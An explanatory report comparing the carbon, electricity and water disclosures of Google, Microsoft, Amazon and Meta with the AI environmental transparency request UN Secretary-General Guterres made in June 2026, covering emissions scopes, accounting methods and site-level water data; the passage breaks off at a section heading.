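# What AI companies disclose about their environmental costs, compared with what UN Secretary-General Guterres asked for in June 2026

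## What did Guterres ask AI companies to disclose?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run in data centers, buildings that hold thousands of computers. The computers draw electricity day and night and give off heat, which operators remove with fans, chillers and, in many places, evaporating water. Data centers and the power plants that supply them also take up land. The large technology companies that own data centers publish yearly sustainability reports that give some account of these environmental costs. The reports usually cover the whole company and don't list AI separately.

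On June 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set out seven steps for dealing with climate change and an energy crisis set off by conflict in the Middle East (Guterres, 2026, *Secretary-General's special address at London Climate Action Week*). The third step, which takes up little more than 200 words of a long speech, concerned AI data centers and proposed an AI Environmental Transparency Initiative. In a single sentence, Guterres asked "every major AI company" to calculate and publish the "full environmental impact of its systems", specifying carbon, water and land footprints, and to commit to powering every data center with renewable energy by 2030.

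Guterres gave two reasons for asking AI companies to disclose their environmental costs. First, data centers could use more power than all but five countries by 2030. Second, people who live near new data centers often do not know what local resources the centers will use.

### What the sentence covers, and what it leaves open

Guterres did not define a "major AI company", and the phrase covers businesses that hold different information. Cloud companies, mainly Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta here, own large data centers and rent out the computing in them or run them for their own services. Model developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train AI models, often on computers rented from a cloud company. Google and Meta do both. Cloud companies have electricity and water records for each building, while model developers know how long they trained a model and how many requests users send to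 it. Working out the footprint of one chatbot requires combining those records, and Guterres did not indicate in the speech who should do that.

The word "systems" is also vague, since it could mean the models or the computers and buildings that run them. "Full" suggests a broad reading that would include making chips and disposing of old servers as well as using electricity. But Guterres then named only carbon, water and land, which leaves out some effects, such as toxic waste, that people near a mine or a scrapyard would care about.

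Guterres was more exact about power, asking for renewable energy, which in ordinary usage excludes nuclear. Amazon and Google both plan to use nuclear as well as solar power to clean up their operations, St. John (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *‘It is time to come clean’*. A company could therefore reach entirely carbon-free electricity and still miss the target. Guterres also did not say whether annual matching would count. Under annual matching, a company buys as much renewable power over a year as it consumes, regardless of when or on which grid that power was generated, so a data center can run on gas at night and still be counted as fully renewable.

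In the speech, Guterres did not specify a reporting template, a method of calculation, or a deadline for disclosure. The 2030 deadline applies only to the power commitment. He named no auditor and no penalty for companies that decline to disclose, and a Secretary-General has no authority to bind private companies.

The UN does not appear to have filled these gaps since the speech. On the day Guterres spoke, United Nations University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026) presented the initiative as already launched and added an aim missing from the speech, that the data should be comparable across companies. Guterres himself said "proposing", and Bloomberg Law's *UN Unveils Proposal to Monitor AI’s Environmental Impact* (2026) likewise described a plan to create an initiative. The later record favors calling it a proposal. Five months after the speech,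 the UN's web page about it, *Special Address by the Secretary-General* (United Nations, 2026), still had no template, deadline or method, and none seems to have appeared elsewhere. Guterres, the initiative's sponsor, also has little time left, since he leaves office on December 31, 2026, as Wright (2026) noted in *'No more hidden costs'* for Euronews.

The missing method is a little surprising, because the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that sets technical standards for information technology, had approved one four months before the speech. Guterres mentioned neither that method, ITU's *Guidelines for assessing the environmental impact of artificial intelligence systems* (2026), nor the companion text that ITU's members are drafting. The 2026 guidelines apply life-cycle assessment to AI, which means adding up a product's effects from raw materials and manufacture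 through use to disposal. They do not cover AI's total effects in a country or worldwide. The companion text, ITU's *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence* at city, country and world level, is meant to cover those. It had a target date of November 2026 and was still under study when ITU last updated its entry.

Governments had also acted before the speech, but not forcefully. In December 2025 the UN Environment Assembly adopted a resolution on the environmental sustainability of AI systems, according to Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Adoption of a first multilateral resolution on AI and the environment*. The Council of the EU, whose members had co-sponsored it, found the final text less ambitious than they had hoped. The *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* followed the speech in November 2026, at COP31, the UN climate conference in Turkey. Its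 signatories support assessing and reporting AI's environmental effects and point to the ITU guidelines as one standard to use, but they affirm that the pledge is voluntary and creates no new obligations. Its preamble lists earlier UN texts on AI and the environment, but not the Guterres initiative.

### The UN University estimate behind the demand

Guterres took the figures in the passage from *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a study published on June 3 by United Nations University, the UN's academic arm. The university says the study's recommendations inspired the initiative. Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026) wanted to look beyond carbon alone, so they estimated the carbon, water and land footprints of the electricity that the world's data centers use.

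A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy that a one-watt device uses in an hour. Aczel and colleagues estimate that generating a typical AI image takes 2.9 Wh, enough to light a 10-watt bulb for about 17 minutes. A thousand watt-hours make a kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on household bills. A million kilowatt-hours make a gigawatt-hour (GWh), and a billion make a terawatt-hour (TWh), the unit used for whole countries' electricity consumption.

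Aczel and colleagues took existing estimates of electricity use, including the International Energy Agency's projection for 2030 and the research firm Gartner's figure for AI's share in 2025, and multiplied them by the worldwide average footprint of a kilowatt-hour. Their totals imply averages of about 420 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO₂e), 10 liters of water and 150 square centimeters of land per kilowatt-hour. CO₂e expresses all greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. For the single image, this gives 1.2 grams of CO₂e, 29 milliliters of water and just under half a square centimeter of land.

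| Estimate by Aczel and colleagues | All data centers, 2025 | AI alone, 2025 | All data centers, 2030 | AI alone, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (TWh) | 448 | 93 | 945 | 378 |
| Carbon (million metric tons CO₂e) | 189 | 40 | 399 | 158 |
| Water (trillion liters) | 4.5 | 0.9 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| Land (square kilometers) | 6,900 | 1,400 | 14,500 | 5,700 |

If data centers were a country, their 2025 electricity total would rank eleventh, between France and Saudi Arabia, and their 2030 total would rank sixth. The last column assumes that AI's share of data-center electricity rises from about a fifth to 40%, as some forecasters expect.

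These estimates are fairly rough. The 2030 carbon figure works out to the same 420 grams per kilowatt-hour as the 2025 one, so it makes no allowance for cleaner grids. Using the world average also ignores where data centers are. Nearly half of them are in the United States, where, by the study's figures, the carbon footprint of a kilowatt-hour is 18% below the world average and the water footprint is at least 43% below. A total weighted by location might well be lower, especially for water. The study also leaves out hardware manufacturing and the water that data centers evaporate on site for cooling, both of which would raise the totals.

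Guterres said that by 2030 data centers could use enough water to meet the basic needs of all 1.3 billion people in sub-Saharan Africa for a year. The comparison rests on the 9.3 trillion liters in the table, at roughly 20 liters per person per day. That figure is the water footprint of generating electricity for all data centers, including those that stream films and process card payments. It excludes water used in the data centers themselves. *UN Scientists* (2026), published by the UN's regional information center (UNRIC), attributes the 945 TWh projected for all data centers to "the global data centres powering artificial intelligence", although AI's projected share is 378 TWh.

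Because the method needs no data from companies, it can cover the whole world, but it cannot distinguish one company from another. The lack of company data is most evident in Aczel and colleagues' estimates for particular products. OpenAI has published no figure for the electricity it used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, so they relied on outside analyses that put it at 50 to 70 GWh. They had no figures for the later GPT-5, so they scaled up from older models to a round 100 GWh. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, they multiplied an assumed 0.42 Wh per text request by 2.5 billion requests a day, which comes to about 383 GWh a year. That estimate would halve or double if the true average per request were half or double the assumed one.

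Such a per-request average also doesn't show how widely energy use varies. Aczel and colleagues collected figures from 0.3 Wh to more than 10 Wh for a text answer from the most advanced models, and up to about 415 Wh for a long, high-resolution video clip. They estimate that everyday use of models, rather than training, accounts for 80% to 90% of AI's energy use.

Climate policy mostly counts carbon, but Aczel and colleagues include water and land because the three footprints often move in different directions. Switching from coal to bioenergy cuts the carbon footprint of electricity by 72% on average, but multiplies the water footprint more than 30 times and the land footprint 100 times. Brazil gets most of its power from dams, and its electricity has a carbon footprint 77% below the world average but water and land footprints nearly three times the average. A company that reports only carbon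 can therefore appear to improve each year while putting more strain on a river basin. This sits a little uneasily with the other half of Guterres's demand, since a data center on renewable power may well have a larger water or land footprint than one on gas. Aczel and colleagues also question whether renewable power makes a data center "green". These trade-offs are a good reason to publish all three figures, though they hardly justify continuing to burn gas.

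The study's recommendations go well beyond the speech. Aczel and colleagues want developers and service providers to publish energy use and the resulting footprints in standard units, with separate figures for training, deployment and each type of task. They want each footprint calculated with both the local power mix and the world average, so that readers can see which communities bear the environmental burden. They want disclosure to be mandatory, comparable and verifiable by outsiders. They propose that governments write these duties into standards and steer new data centers away from places short of water, and that international bodies agree on common methods. They also urge companies to set budgets for energy or computing, because people tend to use AI more as it gets cheaper. Guterres kept the core idea of disclosure but addressed it only to companies and made it voluntary.

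### The measures that companies use

Companies rarely report in the terms of the UN study. Their sustainability reports instead use a few standard measures. To illustrate these, suppose a data center uses 12 million kWh of electricity in a year, of which 10 million reach the computing equipment. The other 2 million go to cooling, lighting and losses in the wiring.

Greenhouse gas accounts sort emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own sources, Scope 2 those from producing the energy it buys, and Scope 3 those from suppliers, customers and other indirect sources. If the imaginary owner's backup diesel generators emit 50 metric tons, those count as Scope 1. If the local grid emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, the 12 million kWh add 4,800 tons to Scope 2. If manufacturing new servers emitted 3,000 tons, those count as Scope 3. Companies calculate Scope 2 in two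 ways, from the average mix of the local grid (location-based) or from the power contracts and certificates they have bought (market-based), and the two results can differ widely.

The scope of an emission also depends on who is reporting it. If a model developer rents the entire building, the 4,800 tons are Scope 2 for the cloud company that buys the power, but usually Scope 3 for the developer, because they are a supplier's emissions. A developer that publishes only Scopes 1 and 2 could therefore report almost no emissions while training very large models.

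Water withdrawal is all the water a site takes in, and water consumption is the part it does not return, mostly because the water evaporates. If the data center takes in 8 million liters and returns 2 million through the sewer, it withdraws 8 million and consumes 6 million. Neither number includes indirect water, which power plants use to generate the data center's electricity. At the UN study's average of 10 liters per kilowatt-hour, the indirect water would be 120 million liters, twenty times what the site consumes. On an American grid it would be at most about 68 million liters, which is still far more than the site consumes.

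Almost every discussion of data centers uses two ratios. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. The imaginary site uses 12 million kilowatt-hours in total and 10 million for computing, so its PUE is 1.2. A perfect score would be 1.0. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of liters used on site per kilowatt-hour of computing energy. The site's WUE is 0.6 if the company counts the 6 million liters consumed, but 0.8 if it counts the 8 million withdrawn, so a WUE means little unless the company states which it counted.

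Both ratios help engineers compare cooling systems, but they are weak evidence for Guterres's purpose because they don't show total electricity or water use. If the owner of a data center builds an identical one next door, total electricity and water use double, but the PUE and WUE stay the same.

### Five tests

Guterres's sentence is too brief to score a company against directly. The tests below are an interpretation of it, with details added from the UN University material behind his sentence. Another reader could reasonably write different tests, and neither Guterres nor any UN body has endorsed these.

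1. Is there a figure for carbon, for water and for land? This comes straight from the speech, and a company can pass on one footprint and fail on another.
2. Does the figure isolate AI? Guterres asked for the impact of an AI company's "systems". A cloud company's total also covers e-mail, film streaming and online shopping, so a reader cannot tell from it what AI costs.
3. Does the figure cover the whole boundary? A boundary is the statement of which activities a figure includes and which it excludes. "Full" impact should mean all three scopes for carbon, indirect as well as on-site water, and the land under power plants as well as under the data center.
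4. Can outsiders compare the figure with other companies' and check it? The speech is silent on this. The aim of comparable data comes from United Nations University, and the call for verification from Aczel and colleagues. A company needs at least to publish its method and units, and an independent auditor would help.
5. Has the company committed to renewable power for every data center by 2030? Here the details of the promise matter, above all whether it rests on annual matching and whether it counts nuclear power.

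The requirement to report AI separately is the most open to dispute. Guterres's figures cover all data centers together, and a company might fairly object to a standard that the UN did not meet. The requirement stays on the list because the speech was about AI, and because readers cannot tell from a combined total whether AI is causing its growth. A stricter reader could add mining and electronic waste, which Aczel and colleagues count among AI's major effects but did not measure.

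Most company reports published in 2026 cover 2025, and companies had largely prepared them before Guterres spoke. The reports show what each company was disclosing when he made his request, so a gap in one of them doesn't mean the company refused it.

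## How much electricity and carbon do the cloud companies report?

Cloud companies document their carbon footprint more fully than the other two footprints Guterres named. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all publish Scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions, and Google and Microsoft also publish their total electricity use. None of the three companies reports AI separately in these totals. Google's totals include Search and YouTube, Microsoft's include Xbox consoles, and Amazon's include delivery vans and grocery stores.

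Microsoft's figures in the table come from its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026*. Most of Google's come from Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* on Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Google's year-over-year changes come from the trade news site ESG Dive. Amazon's figures come from its 2025 sustainability report, except for location-based Scope 2 emissions, which are in a footnote to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* on Amazon. Emissions are in millions of metric tons of CO₂e, and percentages show the change from the year before.

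| | Google | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January–December 2025 | July 2024–June 2025 | January–December 2025 |
| Electricity (TWh) | 43.6 (+37%) | 37.0 (+24%) | — |
| Scope 1 | 0.09 (+20%) | 0.17 (+19%) | 15.4 (+2%) |
| Scope 2, location-based | 15.1 | 12.0 (+21%) | 21.8 |
| Scope 2, market-based | 2.8 (−3%) | 2.7 (about tenfold) | 3.7 (+34%) |
| Scope 3 | 15.9 in full; 11.6 in headline total (+25%) | 18.2 (+12%) | 61.7 (+20%) |
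| All scopes, market-based | 18.8 in full; 14.5 headline (+18%) | 21.1 (+27%) or 20.3 (+25%) | 80.9 (+16%) |
| PUE | about 1.1 (inferred) | — | 1.14 |

A dash marks a figure that the company's report or data sheet does not tabulate.

Meta is missing from the table because its *2025 Sustainability Report* (2025) covers 2024, and a year makes a large difference at these rates of growth. Meta's sustainability site still featured that report in June 2026. Meta does publish detailed data, including an Environmental Data Index from 2025 that is cited in an investor proposal, PRI's *Report or address data center climate goals at Meta*. The proposal's backers want Meta to explain whether and how its AI expansion fits its climate commitments.

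### Electricity, and Amazon's missing total

Google's data centers used 42.4 of the company's 43.6 TWh, or 97%. That is a little over 9% of the 448 TWh that Aczel and colleagues estimated for all the world's data centers in 2025. Google's data centers used 11.8 TWh more than in 2024, according to New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year*.

Microsoft's electricity use more than tripled in five years, from 10.8 TWh in fiscal 2020 to 37.0 TWh in fiscal 2025. Its fiscal year ends in June, so its latest figure covers a period ending six months before Google's. If Microsoft's use kept growing by 24% a year, it would have reached about 41 TWh in calendar 2025, close to Google's.

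Amazon does not report its total electricity use. Its *2025 Sustainability Reporting Framework Summary*, an index to the main report, lists eight pages under "energy consumption". Those pages contain percentages, savings and counts of projects, but not the total. Amazon must know the total, because it divides by that figure to calculate that renewable sources matched 100% of its global electricity use.

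The 131,000 GWh (131 TWh) of carbon-free energy in Amazon's report is the yearly output of projects Amazon has backed, probably including some still under construction, rather than the electricity Amazon consumed. It equals what the whole 42-gigawatt portfolio would generate if it ran at about 36% of its maximum output all year. Despite its title, TechRadar's *Amazon reveals it used more energy than New Zealand in 2025* compares emissions, 80.9 million tons for Amazon against 77.8 million for New Zealand.

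Location-based emissions give a rough estimate of Amazon's missing electricity total. Google emits about 350 grams of CO₂e per kilowatt-hour of electricity on this measure, and Microsoft about 325. If Amazon's grids were similar, its 21.8 million tons would correspond to about 63 to 67 TWh, far more than either rival uses. But Amazon's warehouses and data centers may well be on cleaner or dirtier grids, so the true figure could lie outside that range.

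Amazon is more open about efficiency. It reports a PUE of 1.14, meaning 14% overhead, compared with averages of 1.25 for public cloud companies and 1.63 for organizations that run their own data centers. Google's data centers use 83% less overhead energy than the industry average, according to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*. Google's PUE would then be about 1.04 or 1.11, depending on which of Amazon's two averages is used, and either is slightly better than Amazon's.

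Microsoft's fact sheet has no PUE table, but it gives electricity use per million dollars of revenue, which rose from 75 megawatt-hours in fiscal 2020 to 131 in fiscal 2025.

### Two ways to count the carbon in electricity

Microsoft calculates the emissions from its electricity in two ways. For the location-based figure, it multiplies the electricity it used in each place by the local grid's average emissions per kilowatt-hour. For the market-based figure, it counts the electricity covered by its renewable purchases as zero-emission and uses the grid average for the rest, except in Europe. There it uses the "residual mix", the average for the power that remains after other buyers have claimed their renewable share.

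The imaginary data center described earlier had location-based emissions of 4,800 tons. If its owner buys renewable power or certificates for 11 million of its 12 million kilowatt-hours, its market-based emissions fall to 400 tons, even though the building still uses the same amount of electricity from the same grid.

The two methods can give very different results. In Microsoft's own figures, location-based emissions rose 21% between fiscal 2024 and 2025, from 9.96 to 12.03 million tons, which is about what one would expect from 24% more electricity on slightly cleaner grids. Market-based emissions rose about tenfold, from 0.26 to 2.71 million tons.

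The tenfold rise came mainly from a change in what Microsoft buys and counts. Microsoft had been covering part of its consumption with what it calls spot certificates, unbundled energy certificates bought under short-term deals. It stopped buying them from existing projects in February 2025 and left them out of its accounts for the whole fiscal year, having decided that long-term contracts would do more for its 2030 climate goal. There is a good argument for that decision, since an existing wind farm would probably have run whether or not Microsoft bought its certificates. But the fiscal 2024 figure still includes the benefit of the certificates, so the two years are not directly comparable.

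The change hardly touched North America:

| Microsoft's Scope 2 emissions (thousand tons) | Location-based, fiscal 2025 | Market-based, fiscal 2024 | Market-based, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 6,274 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Asia | 3,140 | 233 | 2,049 |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 2,535 | 25 | 624 |
| Latin America | 81 | 0.1 | 34 |

More than half of Microsoft's location-based emissions come from North America, but its market-based figure there is only 1,232 tons. People living near a Microsoft data center in Virginia or Texas would learn very little about local power plants from that figure. Asia accounts for about a quarter of the company's location-based emissions but three-quarters of its market-based ones.

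Both market-based and location-based figures are needed because each leaves out something important. Between fiscal 2020 and 2024, Microsoft's market-based Scope 2 emissions fell by 43% while its location-based emissions more than doubled. The market-based figures alone would suggest that Microsoft's electricity use was causing less and less carbon to be emitted. But location-based figures give a company no credit for paying for a new solar farm, so they don't distinguish a company that buys a lot of clean power from one that buys none. GreentechLead's *Meta Platforms Sustainability Report 2025* describes Meta's claim of net zero emissions from its operations since 2020. This claim calls for the same caution because it is a market-based result, which Meta reaches by matching its electricity use with renewable energy.

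Location-based figures are probably closer to what Guterres wanted, since he was worried about the demands that data centers make on the places around them. But they are inexact; Microsoft's, for example, use averages from 2023 for American grids and from 2022 for much of the rest of the world. Market-based figures can double-count clean power outside Europe, where, as Ernst & Young note in the Alphabet review, there is no complete residual mix (a grid average that excludes power already claimed). If one company claims a wind farm's output and its neighbor uses the ordinary grid average, which still includes that wind farm, both count the same power.

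Amazon's carbon table includes only the market-based figure of 3.74 million tons, which makes purchased electricity 5% of the company's footprint. The 21.82 million tons in Ernst & Young's footnote would make it 22%. S&P Global (2026) reasonably took the rise in Amazon's Scope 2 emissions as a sign that the company relies partly on conventional power, but the footnote is much stronger evidence. Few readers of the main report are likely to find that footnote.

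### How Google's operational emissions fell

Google's electricity use rose 37% in 2025, the largest increase in the company's history, but its operational emissions fell 2%, to 2.9 million tons. Brandt, Google's chief sustainability officer, presented the drop in emissions as one of the year's highlights in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*.

Google defines "operational emissions" as Scope 1 plus market-based Scope 2. Scope 1, about 3% of the total, rose 20%, which Google attributes to more fuel for backup generators at a growing number of data centers. Scope 2, the other 97%, fell 3%. Google attributes the decrease to obtaining more clean energy on important grids in the United States and Japan, according to ESG Dive.

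In 2025, Google also began using a new kind of certificate that records the hour in which the power was generated, which is stricter evidence than an annual certificate. Some of these hourly certificates came from Google's long-term contracts, but Ernst & Young's account of the method shows that Google bought others on the open market. It is unclear how much of the 3% fall is due to these purchases.

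The share of Google's electricity that came from carbon-free sources fell from about 66% in 2024 to about 65% in 2025. Because its total consumption grew by 37%, these figures imply that its electricity from other sources grew by roughly 40%. A reader who saw only the 2% fall would get the direction of change wrong, although Google publishes both measures and Brandt has acknowledged that the company is building AI infrastructure faster than grids are getting cleaner.

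Google's electricity use in North America produced 11.7 million tons of emissions by the location-based method and 0.8 million by the market-based method. Asia Pacific accounted for only a tenth of Google's electricity use but two-thirds of its market-based Scope 2 emissions, because Google has far fewer renewable energy contracts there.

When Google rents space in another company's data center, it counts the electricity for its own computers in Scope 2, but the electricity for cooling, lighting and security in Scope 3. Emissions from that Scope 3 electricity came to 555,000 tons in 2025. Including them would raise its operational emissions of 2.9 million tons by nearly a fifth, although Google calculates the two figures somewhat differently.

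For 2024, Google similarly reported that its data-center energy emissions fell 12% while its data centers' electricity use rose 27%. Critics quoted by Computer Weekly said Google's claims of progress were "coming up short".

### Chips and buildings

Scope 3 emissions are now the largest part of all three companies' footprints, and they are growing quickly. The Scope 3 emissions in Google's headline total rose 25% in 2025. Google attributes most of the rise to making and shipping computing hardware and to building data centers.

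Microsoft reports most of this under capital goods, meaning long-lived purchases such as servers and buildings. Its capital goods emissions rose 44%, from 6.29 million tons in fiscal 2024 to 9.04 million in fiscal 2025, and now make up half of its Scope 3 emissions. Amazon's capital goods emissions rose 43%, from 11.82 million to 16.96 million tons. That increase accounts for nearly half of the growth in Amazon's total emissions, though its capital goods also include warehouses and other things unrelated to computing.

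The accounting rules make these figures climb steeply during a building boom. A company counts all the emissions from making a server in the year it buys the server, rather than spreading them over the server's working life. If companies stopped expanding, the figures would fall fairly quickly, even while the new data centers kept using power. No such pause seems near, though. McDonnell (2026) reports in *Amazon's rising carbon footprint 'not a one-year story,' CSO says* that Amazon's sustainability chief, Kara Hurst, expects the data-center buildout to keep raising the company's emissions for years.

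Alphabet, citing business confidentiality, combines Google's emissions from capital goods with those from customers' use of its devices, for a total of 8.98 million tons. It says the devices are not a material part of its Scope 3 emissions, so nearly all of the total probably comes from servers, network equipment and buildings. But outsiders cannot tell how much comes from equipment and how much from buildings, or compare Google's capital goods emissions precisely with Microsoft's 9.04 million tons.

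These figures are also much less certain than those for electricity. A company can meter the electricity it uses, but it has to estimate what a factory in Taiwan or a steel mill emitted on its behalf. Microsoft and Google both model the manufacture of their main hardware, part by part. For other purchases, they often multiply what they spent by typical emissions per dollar. If the price of a chip doubles, that method can double its estimated emissions even if nothing changed at the factory. Where Microsoft has no better information, it uses British averages published in 2014 and adjusted for inflation and exchange rates.

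Microsoft calculates 78% of its capital goods emissions from supplier data. Google's comparable figure is about 7%. The companies may define supplier data differently, but a gap this wide suggests that a difference of a few percent between their totals means little.

### Several totals for one year

Microsoft publishes two totals for its carbon emissions in fiscal 2025. The first, 21.12 million tons, follows the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the standard most companies use, and is 26.5% higher than the year before. Microsoft uses the second, 20.29 million tons, to track its 2030 goal, and calculates it using what it calls "management's criteria." The reported 25% rise, from 16.22 million tons, is based on this second total.

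The two totals differ in only three categories of Scope 3:

| Microsoft, fiscal 2025 (thousand tons) | Greenhouse Gas Protocol | Management's criteria | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' use of products | 1,540 | 826 | 714 |
| Transport of supplies | 823 | 743 | 80 |
| Business travel | 239 | 202 | 37 |

Under its own criteria, Microsoft subtracts certificates for cleaner aviation and shipping fuel from its emissions. It also subtracts renewable electricity from the emissions caused by customers powering its devices, and this second deduction explains most of the gap. The fact sheet gives the figures with and without these deductions.

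Either way, the growth rate depends heavily on the certificates that Microsoft gave up. If its market-based Scope 2 emissions had stayed at their fiscal 2024 level, the first total would have risen by about 12%. With location-based Scope 2 emissions in both years, it would have risen by 15%, to 30.4 million tons. Microsoft's stricter accounting therefore made its emissions growth look considerably worse than it was.

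Google's headline total of 14.5 million tons leaves out much more. The full inventory that Ernst & Young reviewed comes to 18.8 million tons, and the whole difference of about 4.3 million is in Scope 3. Google's method doesn't exclude any whole category by name, but it does exclude some food purchasing, along with goods and services for Alphabet that Google considers "peripheral" to its main business or hard to influence.

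Those exclusions probably don't account for the entire difference. All of Alphabet's purchased goods and services come to only 4.0 million tons, including the manufacture of phones and other devices, which is not peripheral. Certificates may account for the rest. ESG Dive notes that Google applies them to part of its suppliers' electricity and to some air freight. Even the full inventory omits categories that Alphabet judges insignificant, such as investments and the disposal of sold products. It also excludes the power that people's own phones and laptops use to reach Google's services.

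Amazon's adjustment is small by comparison. Certificates for cleaner fuels and farming reduced its total by about 0.2 million tons out of 81 million.

These choices can change which company appears to emit more:

| All scopes (million tons) | Google | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline or target-tracking total | 14.5 | 20.3 | 80.9 |
| Full inventory, market-based | 18.8 | 21.1 | 81.0 |
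| Full inventory, location-based | 31.2 | 30.4 | 99.1 |

Google's footprint is more than a quarter smaller than Microsoft's by the totals the companies use to track their goals, but slightly larger on the full location-based count. Microsoft would probably match or exceed Google on that count if its figures ran to December 2025. Amazon's total is far larger on every count, largely because the company also delivers packages. Its Scope 1 emissions, mostly from fuel for vans, trucks and planes, are nearly 180 times Google's.

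## How much water do the cloud companies report, and what do they leave out?

Google's data centers withdrew more than five times as much water as Amazon's in 2025, although Amazon's carbon footprint is several times Google's. Outsiders could not have compared the two companies' data-center water use a year earlier, because Amazon first published a total in June 2026, according to Trellis' *Behind Amazon's industry-leading water efficiency score*. Nobody can yet compare their water use for AI alone, a gap that de Vries-Gao (2025) noted in *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*.

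The companies report water in gallons, liters or megaliters (millions of liters), so the table converts everything to billions of liters. Google's figures come from the tables that Ernst & Young reviewed, Microsoft's from its own fact sheet, and Amazon's from the 2.5 billion gallons that Trellis reports. Meta's is an older total listed by the tracking website AI Water Transparency (2026). A dash means that these sources do not give the figure.

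| Company | Period | What the figure covers | Withdrawn (billion liters) | Consumed (billion liters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2025 | Whole company | 55.6 | 41.1 |
| Google | 2025 | Data centers | 51.3 | 39.8 |
| Microsoft | July 2024–June 2025 | Whole company | 13.3 | 8.2 |
| Amazon | 2025 | Data centers | 9.5 | — |
| Meta | 2023 | Whole company | — | 3.1 |

Press reports sometimes confuse withdrawal with consumption. Quartz (2026) wrote that Amazon "withdrew" 2.5 billion gallons and, in the same sentence, called this its total water consumption. A reader who compared that figure with Microsoft's consumption would conclude that Amazon used more water, although Amazon withdrew less than Microsoft.

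Consumption is also less certain than withdrawal. A water bill records what a site takes in, but most Microsoft sites don't meter what they discharge. Microsoft generally assumes that offices without a discharge meter consume a tenth of the water they withdraw. For data centers, it estimates consumption from efficiency ratios. Google subtracts discharge from withdrawal, and where it has no discharge meter, it assumes that 90% of the water used for kitchens, bathrooms and similar purposes is discharged.

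On-site water use does not have to grow as fast as computing. Microsoft's water consumption has doubled since fiscal 2020, while its electricity use has more than tripled. Meta cut its on-site water consumption by 4% in 2025 even though its electricity use rose 35%, according to figures it published on November 19, 2026 (Harder, 2026, *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%*). Amazon's water withdrawals fell 2% at the sites it owns and operates, but that figure does not cover the sites it rents.

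Google consumed 7.2 billion gallons of freshwater in 2024, according to Axios' *Google pushes water standards amid data center backlash* (2026). Its replenishment figures for 2025 imply that it consumed about 9.9 billion gallons that year, an increase of roughly 37%. Its electricity use rose by the same percentage.

### Figures for single sites

A worldwide total doesn't show how much water a data center takes from a local reservoir. In its 2026 fact sheet, Microsoft listed electricity and water by location for the first time, covering 29 places. The table below gives three examples, with the last column calculated from the other two.

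| Microsoft location, fiscal 2025 | Electricity (GWh) | Water withdrawn (million liters) | Liters per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, Arizona | 954 | 981 | 1.03 |
| Quincy, Washington | 1,382 | 1,292 | 0.94 |
| Dublin, Ireland | 1,309 | 18 | 0.01 |

Microsoft's data centers in Dublin used more electricity than those in Phoenix but withdrew less than a fiftieth of the water, presumably because Dublin's air is cool enough to do most of the cooling. Quincy withdrew the most water of any location, but 74% of it was recycled or otherwise unfit for drinking. Microsoft lists no recycled or undrinkable water for Phoenix.

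The table covers only data centers that Microsoft owns, which account for 43% of its electricity and 36% of its water withdrawals. The rest went to rented data centers, offices, labs, the testing of new buildings and some very small sites, and Microsoft doesn't say how much went to each. The gap is widest in Asia, where the listed locations account for 558 million of the 4,082 million liters Microsoft withdrew. The table also omits water consumption and doesn't mark which locations are short of water. Deloitte reviewed Microsoft's company-wide water totals but not this table.

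Google's site table lists water withdrawal, discharge and consumption for 40 named locations but leaves out their electricity use, so readers can't use it to calculate how efficiently any of them uses water. The largest, in Council Bluffs, Iowa, withdrew 6.6 billion liters in 2025, about half as much as Microsoft withdrew worldwide. Google assigns nearly 9% of its data centers' water consumption to unnamed "other" locations. It also leaves out buildings where it rents only part of the space.

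Google's table also doesn't separate drinking water from recycled water, which can make a site look worse than it is. Its data center in Douglas County, Georgia, withdrew 441 million gallons in 2025. But of the 422 million gallons it withdrew in 2021, only 13 million were drinkable and the rest was treated wastewater, according to Trellis' *Sip or guzzle?*.

As of June 2026, Google and Meta were the only companies reporting water withdrawals for every municipality where they operate, according to Latitude Media's *Amazon finally reports its annual water use at data centers*. But even they report the figures only after a data center is running, too late for the neighbors Guterres had in mind to use them in opposing the site or negotiating over it.

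### Water-stressed areas

Half of Microsoft's withdrawals, 6.7 billion liters, came from areas that the World Resources Institute, a research organization, classifies as under high or extremely high water stress. Google reports in *Innovating across our operations and supply chain* that 87% of its freshwater withdrawals in 2025 came from sources at low or medium risk of depletion or scarcity, which leaves 13% from sources at high risk.

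Google's far lower percentage is weak evidence that it is better placed than Microsoft, because the two companies use different tests and Microsoft's fact sheet describes water stress as a broader idea than scarcity. Google also withdraws so much more water that its 13% could be as much as 7.2 billion liters, slightly more than Microsoft's half.

Amazon's worldwide total doesn't show how much water it drew in dry places. This matters because a company's water use in those places can rise even when its total falls. Meta's on-site water consumption fell 4% overall in one year, while its consumption in highly water-stressed regions rose 24%.

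Google says it considers water cooling only where local water resources are healthy, and otherwise looks for alternatives such as air cooling or recycled water. Its data center in Mesa, Arizona, withdrew only 73 million liters in 2025, which is consistent with this policy, though without an electricity figure one can't rule out that the site is simply small. Its data center in Henderson, Nevada, in the desert outside Las Vegas, consumed 906 million liters, which is harder to reconcile with the policy. Henderson may be older than Google's practice of assessing the local water supply before choosing a design for a new campus.

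### What a company-wide WUE hides

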